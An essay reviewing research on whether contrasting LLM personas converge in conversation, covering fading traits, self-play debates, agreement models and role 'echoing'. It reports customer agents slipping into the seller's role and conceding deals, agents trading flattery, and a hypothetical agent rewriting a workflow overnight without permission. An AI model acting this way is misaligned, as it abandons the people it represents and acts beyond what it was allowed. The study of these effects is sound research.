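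Yang and colleagues attribute such changes to the partner, and Edward may well have followed Henry's lead. But if partners were the only cause, pleasant characters with unpleasant partners should have become less pleasant too. The published rates imply that about 64% of the assigned traits were desirable, so most characters encountered more desirable traits than undesirable ones in their partners. This explains some of the imbalance, but not why desirable traits grew clearer with time. A pull towards an agreeable default would strengthen the pleasant characters and weaken the unpleasant ones. The researchers explain the pleasant characters more simply, saying that extra turns gave them more chances to show their traits. The topics may also have mattered, since they came from accounts of stress and invited sympathy and advice.

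Yang and colleagues tested whether training for good behaviour was responsible by repeating the experiment with Higgs-Llama-3 70B, whose developers trained it for role-play and, according to the paper, did not align it with positive values. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge recognised the assigned trait.

| Assigned trait | GPT-3.5 | Higgs-Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | 45.83 | 90.63 |
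| Neurotic | 68.32 | 96.04 |
| Introverted | 70.77 | 77.31 |
| Closed to experience | 40.00 | 53.33 |
| Unconscientious | 48.94 | 48.94 |
| All undesirable traits | 61.57 | 78.69 |
| All desirable traits | 90.71 | 77.68 |

Yang and colleagues call this "unequivocal evidence" that training in positive values makes negative characters harder to play, but that is too strong, because the two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. Still, the gains are largest for hostile and anxious characters, as one would expect if the explanation were right. Careless characters were exactly as hard for the role-play model as for GPT-3.5, so something other than training in positive values probably makes them hard to play. A model that writes clear, relevant replies may be bad at seeming disorganised, whatever its values.

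### Personas that are alike before they talk

Two agents can also resemble each other from their first message, so their similarity need not come from the conversation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes that included age, occupation, politics and Big Five traits. As each persona, the models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves, with no interaction between personas.

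For the questionnaire, Xiao and colleagues compared the personas with 2,058 Americans. They treated each set of answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and drew a sphere around every human point, just large enough to include a fixed number of other people. They counted the spheres that contained at least one persona, which came to 80% for the best model and 6% for the worst. Most models' personas also formed tighter clusters than people do, and adding more personas barely helped. The researchers call this persona collapse, but *MASCOT* uses the same term for the loss of character during a conversation.

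In some models, the moral judgments were even more uniform. Qwen3-4B's personas effectively used only 1.2 of the five possible answers, and on 17 dilemmas they all gave the same answer. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model. However, the prompt asked each persona to judge as an impartial outside observer, which may have made the models less likely to answer in character.

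On the personality questionnaire, by contrast, opposed personas differed too much. Wherever a model followed its assigned traits closely, the personas with high and low levels of a trait answered more than six standard deviations apart. Among people, a difference of two would be huge. A pair of agents with opposite Big Five traits may therefore start out describing themselves very differently while holding nearly identical moral views. If they agreed on a moral question after a long conversation, an experimenter who had not asked them beforehand might wrongly attribute the agreement to the conversation.

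Xiao and colleagues could not test whether assistant training causes this sameness, because all eight models had already been through it. Further training on role-play increased the sameness, and one Llama model then answered "neither agree nor disagree" to 83.7% of the questionnaire items. The study compares the personas with people and with one another, but not with the model's answers when it has no persona. It therefore shows that the personas are similar to one another, but not whether they are close to the default. The study did not include any of the general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

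### Debates between two copies of one model

Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates between agents with opposed roles. The 20 topics included school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. Each agent's system prompt gave it reasons for one side and told it that it "intrinsically" believed them. The study is only indirect evidence about agents with opposed personalities, because the roles assigned them positions to defend.

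Ko and Geiping compared the messages in a topic-corrected embedding space. In self-play, the models' debates began in much the same region, but each model's debates then moved toward a different one. The models still diverged when the researchers replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral discussants, so the separation did not depend on the agents arguing opposite sides. Ko and Geiping call the regions where the debates end up attractors and conclude that a model's identity shapes them more than the topic does.

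The areas are less distinct than this suggests. The researchers' main separation score is above 1 for every model, but the formula guarantees that result. It divides the average squared distance between two sets of points, which always includes the scatter within each set, by the scatter of one set. A related score, which measures distances from the centre of a model's area, is below 1 for four of the eight models, so those areas overlap considerably with a neighbour's. Grouping the endpoints by model produces better clusters than grouping them by topic, but the clustering by model scores only 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1 in a two-dimensional version of the space.

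The debates also became friendlier. Across self-play and mixed play, a judge model scored messages from −1 to 1 for agreement with the previous message, and the average rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 at the end. Rebuttal fell from about 16% of the argument to 6%. In the self-play transcripts that Ko and Geiping describe, GPT-4o mini finished by repeatedly praising its partner's commitment, Nemotron repeated slogans word for word, and Claude Haiku began to analyse the conversation itself.

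This is roughly what one would expect if opposed agents dropped their roles and returned to a shared character. But few users would recognise the endings as the model's ordinary manner. Each copy was talking to a partner with the same habits, so a slight tendency to praise could prompt praise in return and grow. Ko and Geiping mention this explanation for an earlier finding by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. If the explanation is right, even copies of the same model influence each other, strengthening habits that come from their shared default character.

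### Repetition loops

Some conversations converge without either model returning to a default character. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B that had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Neither model had a persona or any instructions. One continued an opening sentence, the other continued what the first had written, and they alternated this way for 25 rounds. Each could read only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens long.

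Of 50 opening sentences, 35 led to a loop in which both models produced the same or nearly the same text. One conversation began with an odd feeling about train stations at night and soon became a list of sentences such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy." Loops usually lasted until the end of the conversation. The other 15 conversations never fell into a loop, though some turned into computer code or lists of numbers.

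Models without assistant training have no assistant character to return to. The loops that Maiti and colleagues call convergence more likely occurred because repeated text makes further repetition more probable, and these models had no other input. Such loops would certainly produce high similarity scores, but they are weak evidence for any account of personas.

Chat models can also get stuck in repeating patterns with the full conversation in context, as happened in some of Kandra, Demberg and Koller's GPT-4o conversations. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the overlap in wording between consecutive messages rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only to about 0.2 for Claude and Grok. Experimenters who measure similarity late in a conversation should check how much of it comes from agents repeating the same sentences.

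### Debates between different models

Mixed play is a better test of the default-character view because the two models have different default characters. If each model simply returned to its own, its debates should end in the same area whichever model it was paired with.

Ko and Geiping compared the end of each mixed debate with where each model ended up in self-play on the same topic. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, model A's self-play debate ends at (0, 0) and model B's at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 4).

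| Measure | What it captures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | How much closer the mixed endpoints are than the self-play endpoints | 1 − 5/10 | 50% |
| A's partnerward pull | How far A moved along the line towards B's self-play endpoint | 3/10 | 0.3 |
| B's partnerward pull | How far B moved along the line towards A's self-play endpoint | 2/10 | 0.2 |
| Dominance of A over B | B's pull minus A's pull | 0.2 − 0.3 | −0.1 |
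| Off-axis drift, each model | How far the model moved sideways from the line | 4/10 | 0.4 |

The negative dominance means B had slightly more influence on A than A had on B. Off-axis drift ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models moved sideways in the same direction. If B had ended at (8, −4) instead, both pulls and both drifts would be the same, but the contraction would fall from 50% to about 6%.

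Contraction compares the end of two models' debate with the ends of two other debates, not with its own start, so it does not show that the models grew more alike as they talked. If A and B had started 4 units apart and finished 5 apart, the contraction would still be 50%. This could easily happen, since the models in self-play started close together and then separated.

Over 17 pairings, the average contraction was 23.6%. The table gives some of the individual results, with 95% intervals.

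| Pair | Contraction | Model with more influence, and its dominance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% (63.5 to 72.2) | GPT-4o mini, 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% (45.6 to 58.4) | GPT-4o mini, 0.245 |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% (29.4 to 42.7) | Claude Haiku, 0.484 |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% (−5.5 to 16.8) | Claude Haiku, 0.538 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% (−11.9 to 9.0) | Gemini Flash, 0.332 |

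The interval includes zero for four of the 17 pairings. Ko and Geiping also warn that averaging each model's endpoints over all topics before measuring distances would have given a contraction of 44.0%, nearly twice as much, because averaging cancels out differences within each topic.

The average pull ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Ko and Geiping describe Haiku as a strong attractor that resists its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano as malleable. They base their description of GPT-4.1 nano on a single partner, GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same developer.

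### How much of this is the partner's influence?

A supporter of the default-character view could reasonably object that these measures exaggerate the partner's influence. The two mixed endpoints come from one conversation, whereas the self-play endpoints come from two separate ones, and correcting for the topic does not remove this difference. If a debate about banning phones in schools turns to emergencies, both agents will write about emergencies, and their messages will be closer for that reason alone.

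Chance variation between debates can also look like pull. Each self-play debate has quirks that neither a second self-play debate nor the partner's endpoint would share, so the second debate would appear to have moved partway towards the partner although no partner was involved. Based on the published figures for scatter, this effect might produce a pull of up to 0.25 for Gemini Flash and 0.67 for Nemotron, compared with observed pulls of 0.540 and 0.588. These estimates are upper limits, because they treat all the variation between topics as chance, but they make Nemotron's pull hard to interpret. Ko and Geiping did calculate a baseline of this kind for off-axis drift. It was 0.752, against an observed average of 0.817, so most of the sideways movement was ordinary variation and little of it was a new style created by the pairing.

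Some influence remains after allowing for these objections. Gemini Flash's pull is more than twice what chance could produce. Gemini Flash also moved much further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it, although chance alone should have made Haiku look more malleable, because its self-play endpoints are more scattered. Qwen and Grok appear twice among the 17 pairings, once in each order, and Qwen had more influence both times, by 0.227 and 0.264.

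The styles of the messages give more direct evidence. The judge model classified about a third of Haiku's argument in self-play as comments on the conversation itself, compared with 12% for Qwen, the next highest. When other models debated Haiku, their share of such comments was on average 15 percentage points higher than in self-play. In the debate about phones, Haiku asked whether they had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller Gemini model, praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to discuss the conversation too. It may only have been responding to Haiku, but returning to its own habits would not have led it to discuss the conversation.

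Flattery is less informative. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini fell into a long exchange of compliments about school uniforms, but both models are prone to flattery when talking to copies of themselves, so either could have reached the same ending without the other.

The agents' opinions fit either explanation. Ko and Geiping had them rate their agreement with statements about the topic after each turn. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards neutral answers whichever side they were defending. They may have been compromising with their opponents, or dropping the belief they were assigned. Grok stayed strongly supportive, so it seems to have kept its role. But Grok also leaned towards support as a neutral discussant, so its default may have helped keep it supportive.

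Mixed play therefore rules out the strongest form of the view, that each agent returns to its default whatever its partner does. It does not show how much the default contributes when one model plays both agents. Ko and Geiping's measures cannot be calculated in that case, because the two self-play endpoints would be the same point and the line between them would have no length. An experimenter would need other reference points, such as the point each persona reaches when paired with a like-minded partner.

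The best evidence that a partner influences an agent when both share a default is still Kandra, Demberg and Koller's comparison of partners with strangers, in which all the agents ran on GPT-4o. They found a small effect, so a return to the default character could explain much of any larger convergence between two personas of one model.

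## The view that personas last and only parts of behaviour converge

A persona prompt shapes an agent's wording, how it describes itself, the opinions it defends and the role it plays, among other things, and these can change separately. Two colleagues may pick up each other's phrases over the years while one stays a pessimist and the other an optimist. Similarly, two agents might come to sound alike, or to agree on a question, and still have contrasting personas.

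Some earlier results fit this view. Frisch and Giulianelli's creative agents kept rating themselves as before while their vocabulary changed. Grok kept its stance in debates while its messages became more similar to its opponents'.

The view would explain very little if any surviving trace of a persona counted as evidence for it. It becomes testable if the surviving part has to affect what the agent does, and if a persona that is no longer visible is expected to reappear when the conversation becomes relevant to it.

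### Steady self-descriptions and fading behaviour

Two measures diverge most clearly in the ADHD personas that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested. Their study began with 3,473 separate runs in which an agent described a working day and then filled in the questionnaire. At this stage, the agents expressed their assigned personas whichever model played them. The persona accounted for 92% of the variation in the agents' own scores and 90% of the variation in the observers' ratings. The choice among seven models accounted for less than 3%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions and agreed closely with the judge models.

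The researchers then ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral listener. The table gives average scores out of 36.

| Assigned symptoms | Own score, turn 6 | Own score, turn 18 | Observers' score, turn 6 | Observers' score, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

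In the observers' ratings, the gap between the strong-symptom and weak-symptom agents shrank by about a fifth, from 17.4 to 13.7. The agents therefore converged, although they never met. But most of the gap remained, and the strong-symptom agents were still far from the agents without a persona. The strong-symptom agents' ratings fell by 5.5 points when GPT-5.1 played them and by 1.6 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

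The steady self-descriptions are weak evidence that the whole persona survived. An agent still has its persona prompt in context when it fills in the questionnaire, so it can score 28 every time by consulting the prompt. Self-ratings also differed from behaviour in the agents without a persona, which gave themselves about 15 points although observers saw hardly any symptoms in what they wrote. A steady score shows that the model can still use the instruction when asked about it. GPT-4o could likewise repeat earlier instructions that it was failing to follow.

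### Fewer occasions to show a persona

The observers' scores might have fallen because the conversation moved to subjects where the symptoms don't show. An agent chatting about lunch has little reason to mention a lost notebook. The same group tested this in a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which five models played students talking about their school day for nine rounds. In some conversations, another model played a friend and asked unscripted open questions. In others, the student answered fixed questions about a long lecture, group work and homework, each followed by two standard requests to explain further.

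Three judge models rated each block of three rounds separately. In the earlier study they had rated the whole conversation so far, so the growing length of the text might have affected their scores. The strong-symptom students' ratings fell by 4.0 points with the free-form friend but only 0.1 with the fixed questions, which the researchers describe as a 97% reduction in drift.

This is good evidence that a score can fall without the agent losing its persona. However, the fixed questions came close to asking for the symptoms. For example, one asked whether the student had any difficulties in working with others. An agent could explain its poor concentration in an orderly paragraph and still score highly, so the result shows that agents kept describing their symptoms but is weaker evidence of whether they kept acting them out. The researchers warn that a tight script can mechanically draw out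 the characteristics it is supposed to measure.

The listener in both studies was neutral, but the same problem could easily arise between two contrasting agents, because each partly determines what the other talks about. If a cheerful agent keeps returning to its holiday plans, a gloomy partner has few chances to express gloom. The two would appear to be converging, even though the gloomy agent might have been as gloomy as ever if they had discussed its job.

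### What fades in very long conversations

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded even when agents had the same occasions to show them early and late in a dialogue. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some dialogues were persona-directed, with questions about the character, such as its favourite book. Others were goal-oriented, with requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary in Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

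A judge model also rated the dialogues for the character's knowledge, its style and whether the agent stayed in character. All three ratings declined, and they declined more in the goal-oriented dialogues, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length. That fits the idea that a conversation can help maintain a persona by giving the agent occasion to use it. But the agents also got worse at answering test questions about their character's background and expertise, and this decline did not differ significantly between the two kinds of dialogue. Every agent was asked those questions at every stage, so a lack of occasions to use the persona can't explain the decline.

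The characters' Big Five scores, taken from interviews, also drifted towards the model's default, while the ADHD personas' questionnaire scores stayed steady. The difference may be due to the much longer conversations, or to the models, some of which had only 4 billion parameters. The questionnaire may also have been an easier test, because it measured the condition that the ADHD prompts described, whereas an interviewer's open questions require an agent to work out what Lestat would say.

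Even so, the personas faded only partly. The researchers looked for word patterns that distinguished each character's answers from the default ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. After a full dialogue there were 41% fewer of these patterns, so more than half of the measurable contrast in wording remained. Larger models lost less of their personas, but even the largest lost some.

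Some of the losses went well beyond style. After 102 rounds of questions about its persona, one agent playing Lestat dropped the role, at least for one reply, when it refused to answer a question about drugs by saying "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". The view that personas last therefore fits conversations of ten or twenty messages much better than these, where knowledge, style, self-description and role all moved towards the model's default.

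### Five characters discuss permission

None of these agents had a partner with a contrasting persona. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026) put five contrasting personas into one discussion. They based the personas on 41,300 posts from Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where AI agents write the posts. A program sorted the posts into five groups by meaning, and GPT-4o wrote a persona for each: a crypto trader, a tinkerer who optimises systems, a disruptive "Chaos Agent", a loyal companion and an existentialist.

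The five then spent nine rounds discussing whether an agent should act without permission. A human moderator stepped in three times. In round 3 the moderator asked about an agent that had rewritten someone's workflow overnight, in round 5 asked for a specific rule, and in round 8 made each character choose between an agent that always waits and one that acts freely but sometimes causes disruption.

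Amin and colleagues report that the text grew more similar after each intervention and then less similar as the characters returned to their own positions. Similarity peaked at 0.854 in round 3 and was lowest, at 0.601, in round 9. If the personas had been fading steadily, similarity should not have been lowest at the end.

However, Amin and colleagues computed this measure from embeddings of whole rounds, over a window of two rounds, so it may largely reflect how much the discussion changed from one round to the next. Discussing the same question would also make any five speakers sound more alike for a while.

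The final choices are more informative. The Chaos Agent preferred the agent that acts, and the tinkerer did not reply. The other three characters preferred the agent that waits, but for different reasons. The trader wrote about risk, the companion about the group's trust and the existentialist about personal meaning. If an experimenter had recorded only the choices, these three personas would have appeared to merge.

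Amin and colleagues also tested whether a program could match each message to the persona description it most resembled. It was right for 33 of the 44 messages, or 75%, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy ranged from eight out of eight for the tinkerer to three out of nine for the existentialist. The tinkerer's technical vocabulary made it easy to recognise, and an agent can keep using its persona's vocabulary without keeping much else. These results come from a single conversation, which the researchers call illustrative.

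### A model of how pairs come to agree

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied agreement on a much larger scale. They gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. One persona might rely on intuition while the other planned carefully, or one might value its own wealth while the other preferred to leave resources under human control. They tested three open models, Ministral 3 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, on up to 300 scenarios from each of five datasets, which covered everyday dispositions, management dilemmas, wealth-seeking, cooperation between copies of an AI, and international survey questions.

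In each round, both agents wrote their messages at the same time and ended them with A or B. The letter was removed before a message was passed on, so an agent could be swayed only by its partner's arguments. The researchers analysed the conversations that began in disagreement.

To describe how agreement spreads, they treated each pair as being in one of two states, agreeing or disagreeing, and assumed that the next state depends only on the present one. Mathematicians call this a first-order Markov process. It has two parameters:

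- a, the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees in the next round
- b, the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round

If a share p of the pairs agree now, the share in the next round is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

The first term counts the pairs that go on agreeing, and the second counts those that have just come to agree. When every pair starts in disagreement, repeating this step t times gives

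p(t) = b / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^t)

Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.15 (invented values). Then b / (a + b) is 0.75 and 1 − a − b is 0.8, so the share of agreeing pairs is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8^t).

| Round | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 67% |
| Limit | 75% |

The share of agreeing pairs levels off at 75% because equal numbers of pairs then start and stop agreeing. In each round, 5% of the agreeing pairs stop agreeing and 15% of the disagreeing pairs start, and each of these groups is 3.75% of all pairs. The levelling off is therefore not evidence that the pairs still disagreeing have firmer personas, since they may not be the same pairs from one round to the next.

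In the real conversations, the model's predictions were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for predictions that assumed a constant rate of agreement. Letting the next state depend on the previous two rounds reduced the error only to 6.3.

A model can fit the average well even if individual pairs behave very differently from what it assumes. Suppose instead that a quarter of the pairs never agree, and that each of the others has a 20% chance per round of agreeing for good. The share of agreeing pairs is again 0.75 × (1 − 0.8^t), but in the first case every pair agrees sooner or later and some of them change back.

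Distinguishing these cases requires the histories of individual pairs, which differed greatly between models. Ministral's agents changed their answers about 2.5 times each per conversation, and in 48% of its conversations both agents changed in the same round at least once. Gemma's agents changed their answers 0.26 times on average. About 61% of Gemma's conversations that began in disagreement also ended in disagreement, compared with 25% for Qwen and 18% for Ministral. Gemma looks more like the group with firm holdouts, and Ministral more like the one that keeps switching.

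The two-state model also can't detect an exchange of positions, because a pair that swaps answers still counts as disagreeing. This happens in a Ministral conversation that Simhi and colleagues print, about what the model should charge for solving world hunger. The agent that valued its own wealth first chose at least $200 an hour, and the other chose to charge nothing. In the next round they swapped. Yet both had argued for the fee from the start, so their chosen answers differed while their reasoning was almost the same. At least for Ministral, the stated choice is an unreliable guide even to an agent's opinion.

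### Agreement before the internal change

Simhi and colleagues also looked for agreement inside the models by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity as it chose its letter. The classifier was trained to recognise whether the choice matched the partner's last one. In individual conversations, its score was erratic and changed direction in more than half of the rounds. Averaged over many conversations, the score generally rose with the rate of stated agreement, although it stayed almost flat in four of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

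They then compared the internal scores of agents that had just switched to their partner's answer with scores from conversations in which the pair had agreed all along. The two sets of scores were still distinguishable after the switch and grew more similar over the next three rounds, so the internal change followed the stated agreement.

A supporter of lasting personas could say that the old disposition was still present after the agent changed its answer. A plainer explanation is that the internal difference may simply reflect the recent dispute, because an agent that has just changed sides has its own arguments for the other side in its context, unlike one that agreed from the beginning. Simhi and colleagues did not test whether the internal score affects what the agents write.

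They also found that Qwen and Gemma used more hedging phrases in the three rounds after a change of mind. This doesn't necessarily show lingering doubt, because their list of phrases includes "I concede" and "updating my position", and the prompt told agents to say explicitly if they changed their view. Such phrases would become more common after a change of mind even if the agent had no doubts left.

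### Why agreeing on a decision is not personality convergence

A cautious person and an impulsive one can both decide to take the train, one because it is safe and the other because it leaves in five minutes. Their personalities have not changed, and they may well choose differently next time. To show that two agents' personalities had converged, an experimenter would need to find that they made similar choices for similar reasons across new situations where they would normally differ.

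The opposing personas in Simhi and colleagues' study also agreed quite often before either had read the other's messages. With Ministral and Qwen, the personas initially disagreed in only about 43% of scenarios. This may mean that the personas were weak from the start, or that many scenarios had one option that suited both. Either way, because matching answers were so common at the start, a matching answer at the end of a conversation is poor evidence that a persona's character changed.

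The prompts also encouraged agents to change their minds. They described the impulsive persona as willing to "genuinely engage with arguments for caution and careful planning", and the instructions for each round described revising a view in response to strong arguments as natural and good. An agent that gave way to a persuasive partner was arguably playing its part correctly. Testing how well a stubborn persona resists persuasion would require a prompt that describes one.

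Agreement still matters even when other parts of a persona last. If a company's purchasing agent gives in to the seller, the company loses money even if the agent keeps its cautious tone. The separation between parts of a persona can therefore harm users as well as help them, because an agent may still sound the same after conceding everything important.

### The argument from Whole Trait Theory

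People also behave differently in different company, and psychologists don't usually conclude that their personalities have disappeared. Whole Trait Theory, developed by William Fleeson and his colleagues, describes a trait as the whole range of a person's momentary behaviour, with a typical level and spread. An introvert is quiet on average but may be loud at a sister's wedding.

Suppose a cool character's warmth averages 3 out of 10 but ranges from 1 to 6 depending on its partner, while a warm character's averages 8 and ranges from 5 to 10. If both score 6 in one conversation, each is still within its normal range. An experimenter who saw only that conversation would report complete convergence, even though the characters' averages are 5 points apart.

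Han, Kwon and Gratch apply the theory to language models in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They interpret the differences between their four kinds of dialogue as sensible adjustment to the situation rather than inconsistency. The prompts still affected what the agents did. In the refund negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of their claim by the last turns, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10%.

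The case for adjustment is less secure because how much the agents' expression varied depended on the instrument. In the survival task, the personality classifier found weak contrasts, but a judge model found strong ones. Word counts barely varied across the four settings, with positive emotion making up about 10.3% of the agreeable agents' words and 4.6% of the disagreeable agents' words in each. The partner never had a persona, so the study can't show whether an agent adjusts sensibly to a partner with a contrasting persona.

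The human evidence in this comparison is also uncertain for written text. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological dimensions, and attributed about 74% of the variation to differences between one person's posts. But that share includes measurement error, which may be large. Their two scoring methods, applied to the same posts, had an average correlation of only 0.06 for individual traits. Stronger support for the theory comes from decades of research in which psychologists followed people from one moment to the next.

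Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, found a further difficulty when they used the same posts to test simulated users. After correcting for the small number of posts per person, they estimated that stable differences between real users accounted for about 1% of the variation in Big Five scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the users from fixed personas, that share was 91%, and it was still 80% when the prompt also mentioned the forum. Noisy scoring must have lowered the figure for real users somewhat, but the gap is very large. These personas hardly responded to their situation, so it would be odd to credit language models in general with human flexibility. However, the agents answered with ratings, and the ADHD personas also kept their ratings steady while their conversation changed.

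The usual reply to the argument from Whole Trait Theory is that experimenters assign a persona because they want it to last. In a simulated quarrel, for example, the stubborn party has to stay stubborn, even if a change of heart might look more human. This reply is strongest when the prompt specifies particular conduct, such as refusing any offer below a certain price. It is weaker when the prompt says only that a character is introverted, because someone who writes that wouldn't expect the character to be as quiet with an old friend as with a stranger.

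Whole Trait Theory also requires behaviour to vary with the situation and to return when the situation changes again. A test of this has to change the situation within one conversation, because an agent that starts a new one has a fresh context and its full persona, and so recovers automatically. The students with ADHD symptoms came close to passing such a test, because they kept describing their symptoms as the questions moved between lectures, group work and homework. The fictional characters did worse. The longer the conversation had lasted, the less they sounded like themselves when answering the same questions, and changes such as a vampire introducing himself as a helpful assistant are hard to count as variation within a personality.

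## Whether convergence appears across models and grows with longer dialogue

Many of the results behind the four explanations come from studies that each tested only one model. Frisch and Giulianelli used GPT-3.5, and Kandra, Demberg and Koller used GPT-4o, so either effect could be specific to the model tested. The conversations were also mostly short, so it is unclear whether two agents keep growing more alike or stop after a few messages.

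Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce made the widest comparison of models in paired conversation. They studied echoing, an extreme kind of convergence in which one agent adopts the other's role.

### Customers' agents that act like sellers

In three of the four settings, a customer's agent negotiated with a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. The fourth was a medical consultation between a doctor and a patient. The researchers paired 22 customers with three sellers, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected more than 2,500 conversations. The customers were variants of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Some of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, and the researchers counted each level of reasoning effort as a separate customer.

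The two agents had partly conflicting goals. In the hotel setting, the customer's agent gained a point for every dollar it saved from a $150 budget, while the hotel's agent gained a tenth of a point for every dollar of profit and ten points for completing a booking.

The researchers use the term "echoing" for cases that may well have different causes. In one conversation, the hotel's agent confirmed a room at $140 and told "Mr. Smith" that he was all set. The customer's agent confirmed the same booking back to the hotel and said it looked forward to "welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel". Most of this reply repeated the hotel's last message. In another conversation, a seller said it had no details about the battery cells a buyer wanted, and the buyer's agent then wrote a sales proposal itself, for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. The buyer's agent had no proposal to copy, and it seems to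 have taken over a role that the seller was failing to perform.

Echoing does not always cost the customer money. In one conversation, a car dealer offered a Toyota for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent, talking like a salesperson, offered to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer accepted. The researchers report that the value of deals varied a lot within the same set-up, but they give no figures comparing deals with and without echoing. They looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a deal, about 93% of the total.

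### Which models echoed, and how often

GPT-4o judged whether either agent had slipped into the other's role (echoing). The paper reports that people reviewed 150 conversations, but their 91.1% agreement with the judge and the paper's other percentages fit a sample of 90. If the sample was 90, people confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 conversations the judge had flagged and found it in two of the 45 it had not.

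Other judge models flagged echoing in 38% to 46% of a sample in which GPT-4o flagged 28%. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that their published rates may therefore be too low, but the human check implies that GPT-4o's overall rate was about right. The check also implies that GPT-4o wrongly flags roughly 5% of conversations without echoing, so a very low rate is hard to distinguish from zero.

The average rate across the three sales settings ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. The table shows the models used for the customers that had the clearest figures, with a range where the rate varied between settings.

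| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing | Average turn of first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 3–4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 3–4 |

A model's rate of echoing in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in another. GPT-4o's agents echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply orders. If the researchers spread their conversations evenly, each figure comes from about 30 conversations. The gap between cars and supplies is too large to be chance, but the gap between hotels and supplies could easily be. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied just as much between settings. In the medical consultations, most models did not echo at all, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30%.

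Reasoning made little difference to how often models echoed. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and non-reasoning models in 37.7%, and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The 37.7% looks too high to be an average over every non-reasoning model, given the low rates for GPT-4.1 and the two Llama models. Models that can run with or without reasoning echoed in both modes.

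Clearer instructions did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in well over half of its conversations with the most explicit version of the prompt, which stated that the customer's agent represented "the customer's interests only". But every version of the customer's prompt for the hotel setting also included the sentence "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and a mention of a commission, both of which suit a seller better. The shortest version introduced the model only as "a customer agent", which could mean someone who works in customer service. Some of the echoing may have come from these instructions rather than from the partner.

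### Why taking over a role differs from a blending of traits

Traits such as warmth vary by degree, and two agents can become equally warm while each still bargains for its own side. A role determines whose interests an agent serves and what it is entitled to do. When a customer's agent starts to speak for the hotel, nobody represents the customer, even if the two agents' styles are no closer than before.

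The two kinds of change also need different measures. For traits, an experimenter checks whether the distance between the agents has shrunk. An echoing rate is the share of conversations in which an agent stepped out of its role at least once, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's 70% doesn't measure how much the gap between customer and seller shrank. A customer's agent that echoed once might have gone back to its role in the next message.

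The Salesforce study can't show personalities blending, because its agents had opposing roles and goals but no contrasting traits. In the hotel setting, both agents' prompts included the instruction to "be conversational and friendly".

Customers' agents also did most of the echoing. The researchers suggest that models learn to play service staff during training, while the human is nearly always the customer. If so, a customer's agent that starts offering help may be returning to the model's default character, which resembles its partner's role. One customer's agent referred to "the user" in its private reasoning, as an assistant would. Luo and Laban's client made a similar mistake when it began giving its adviser budgeting advice.

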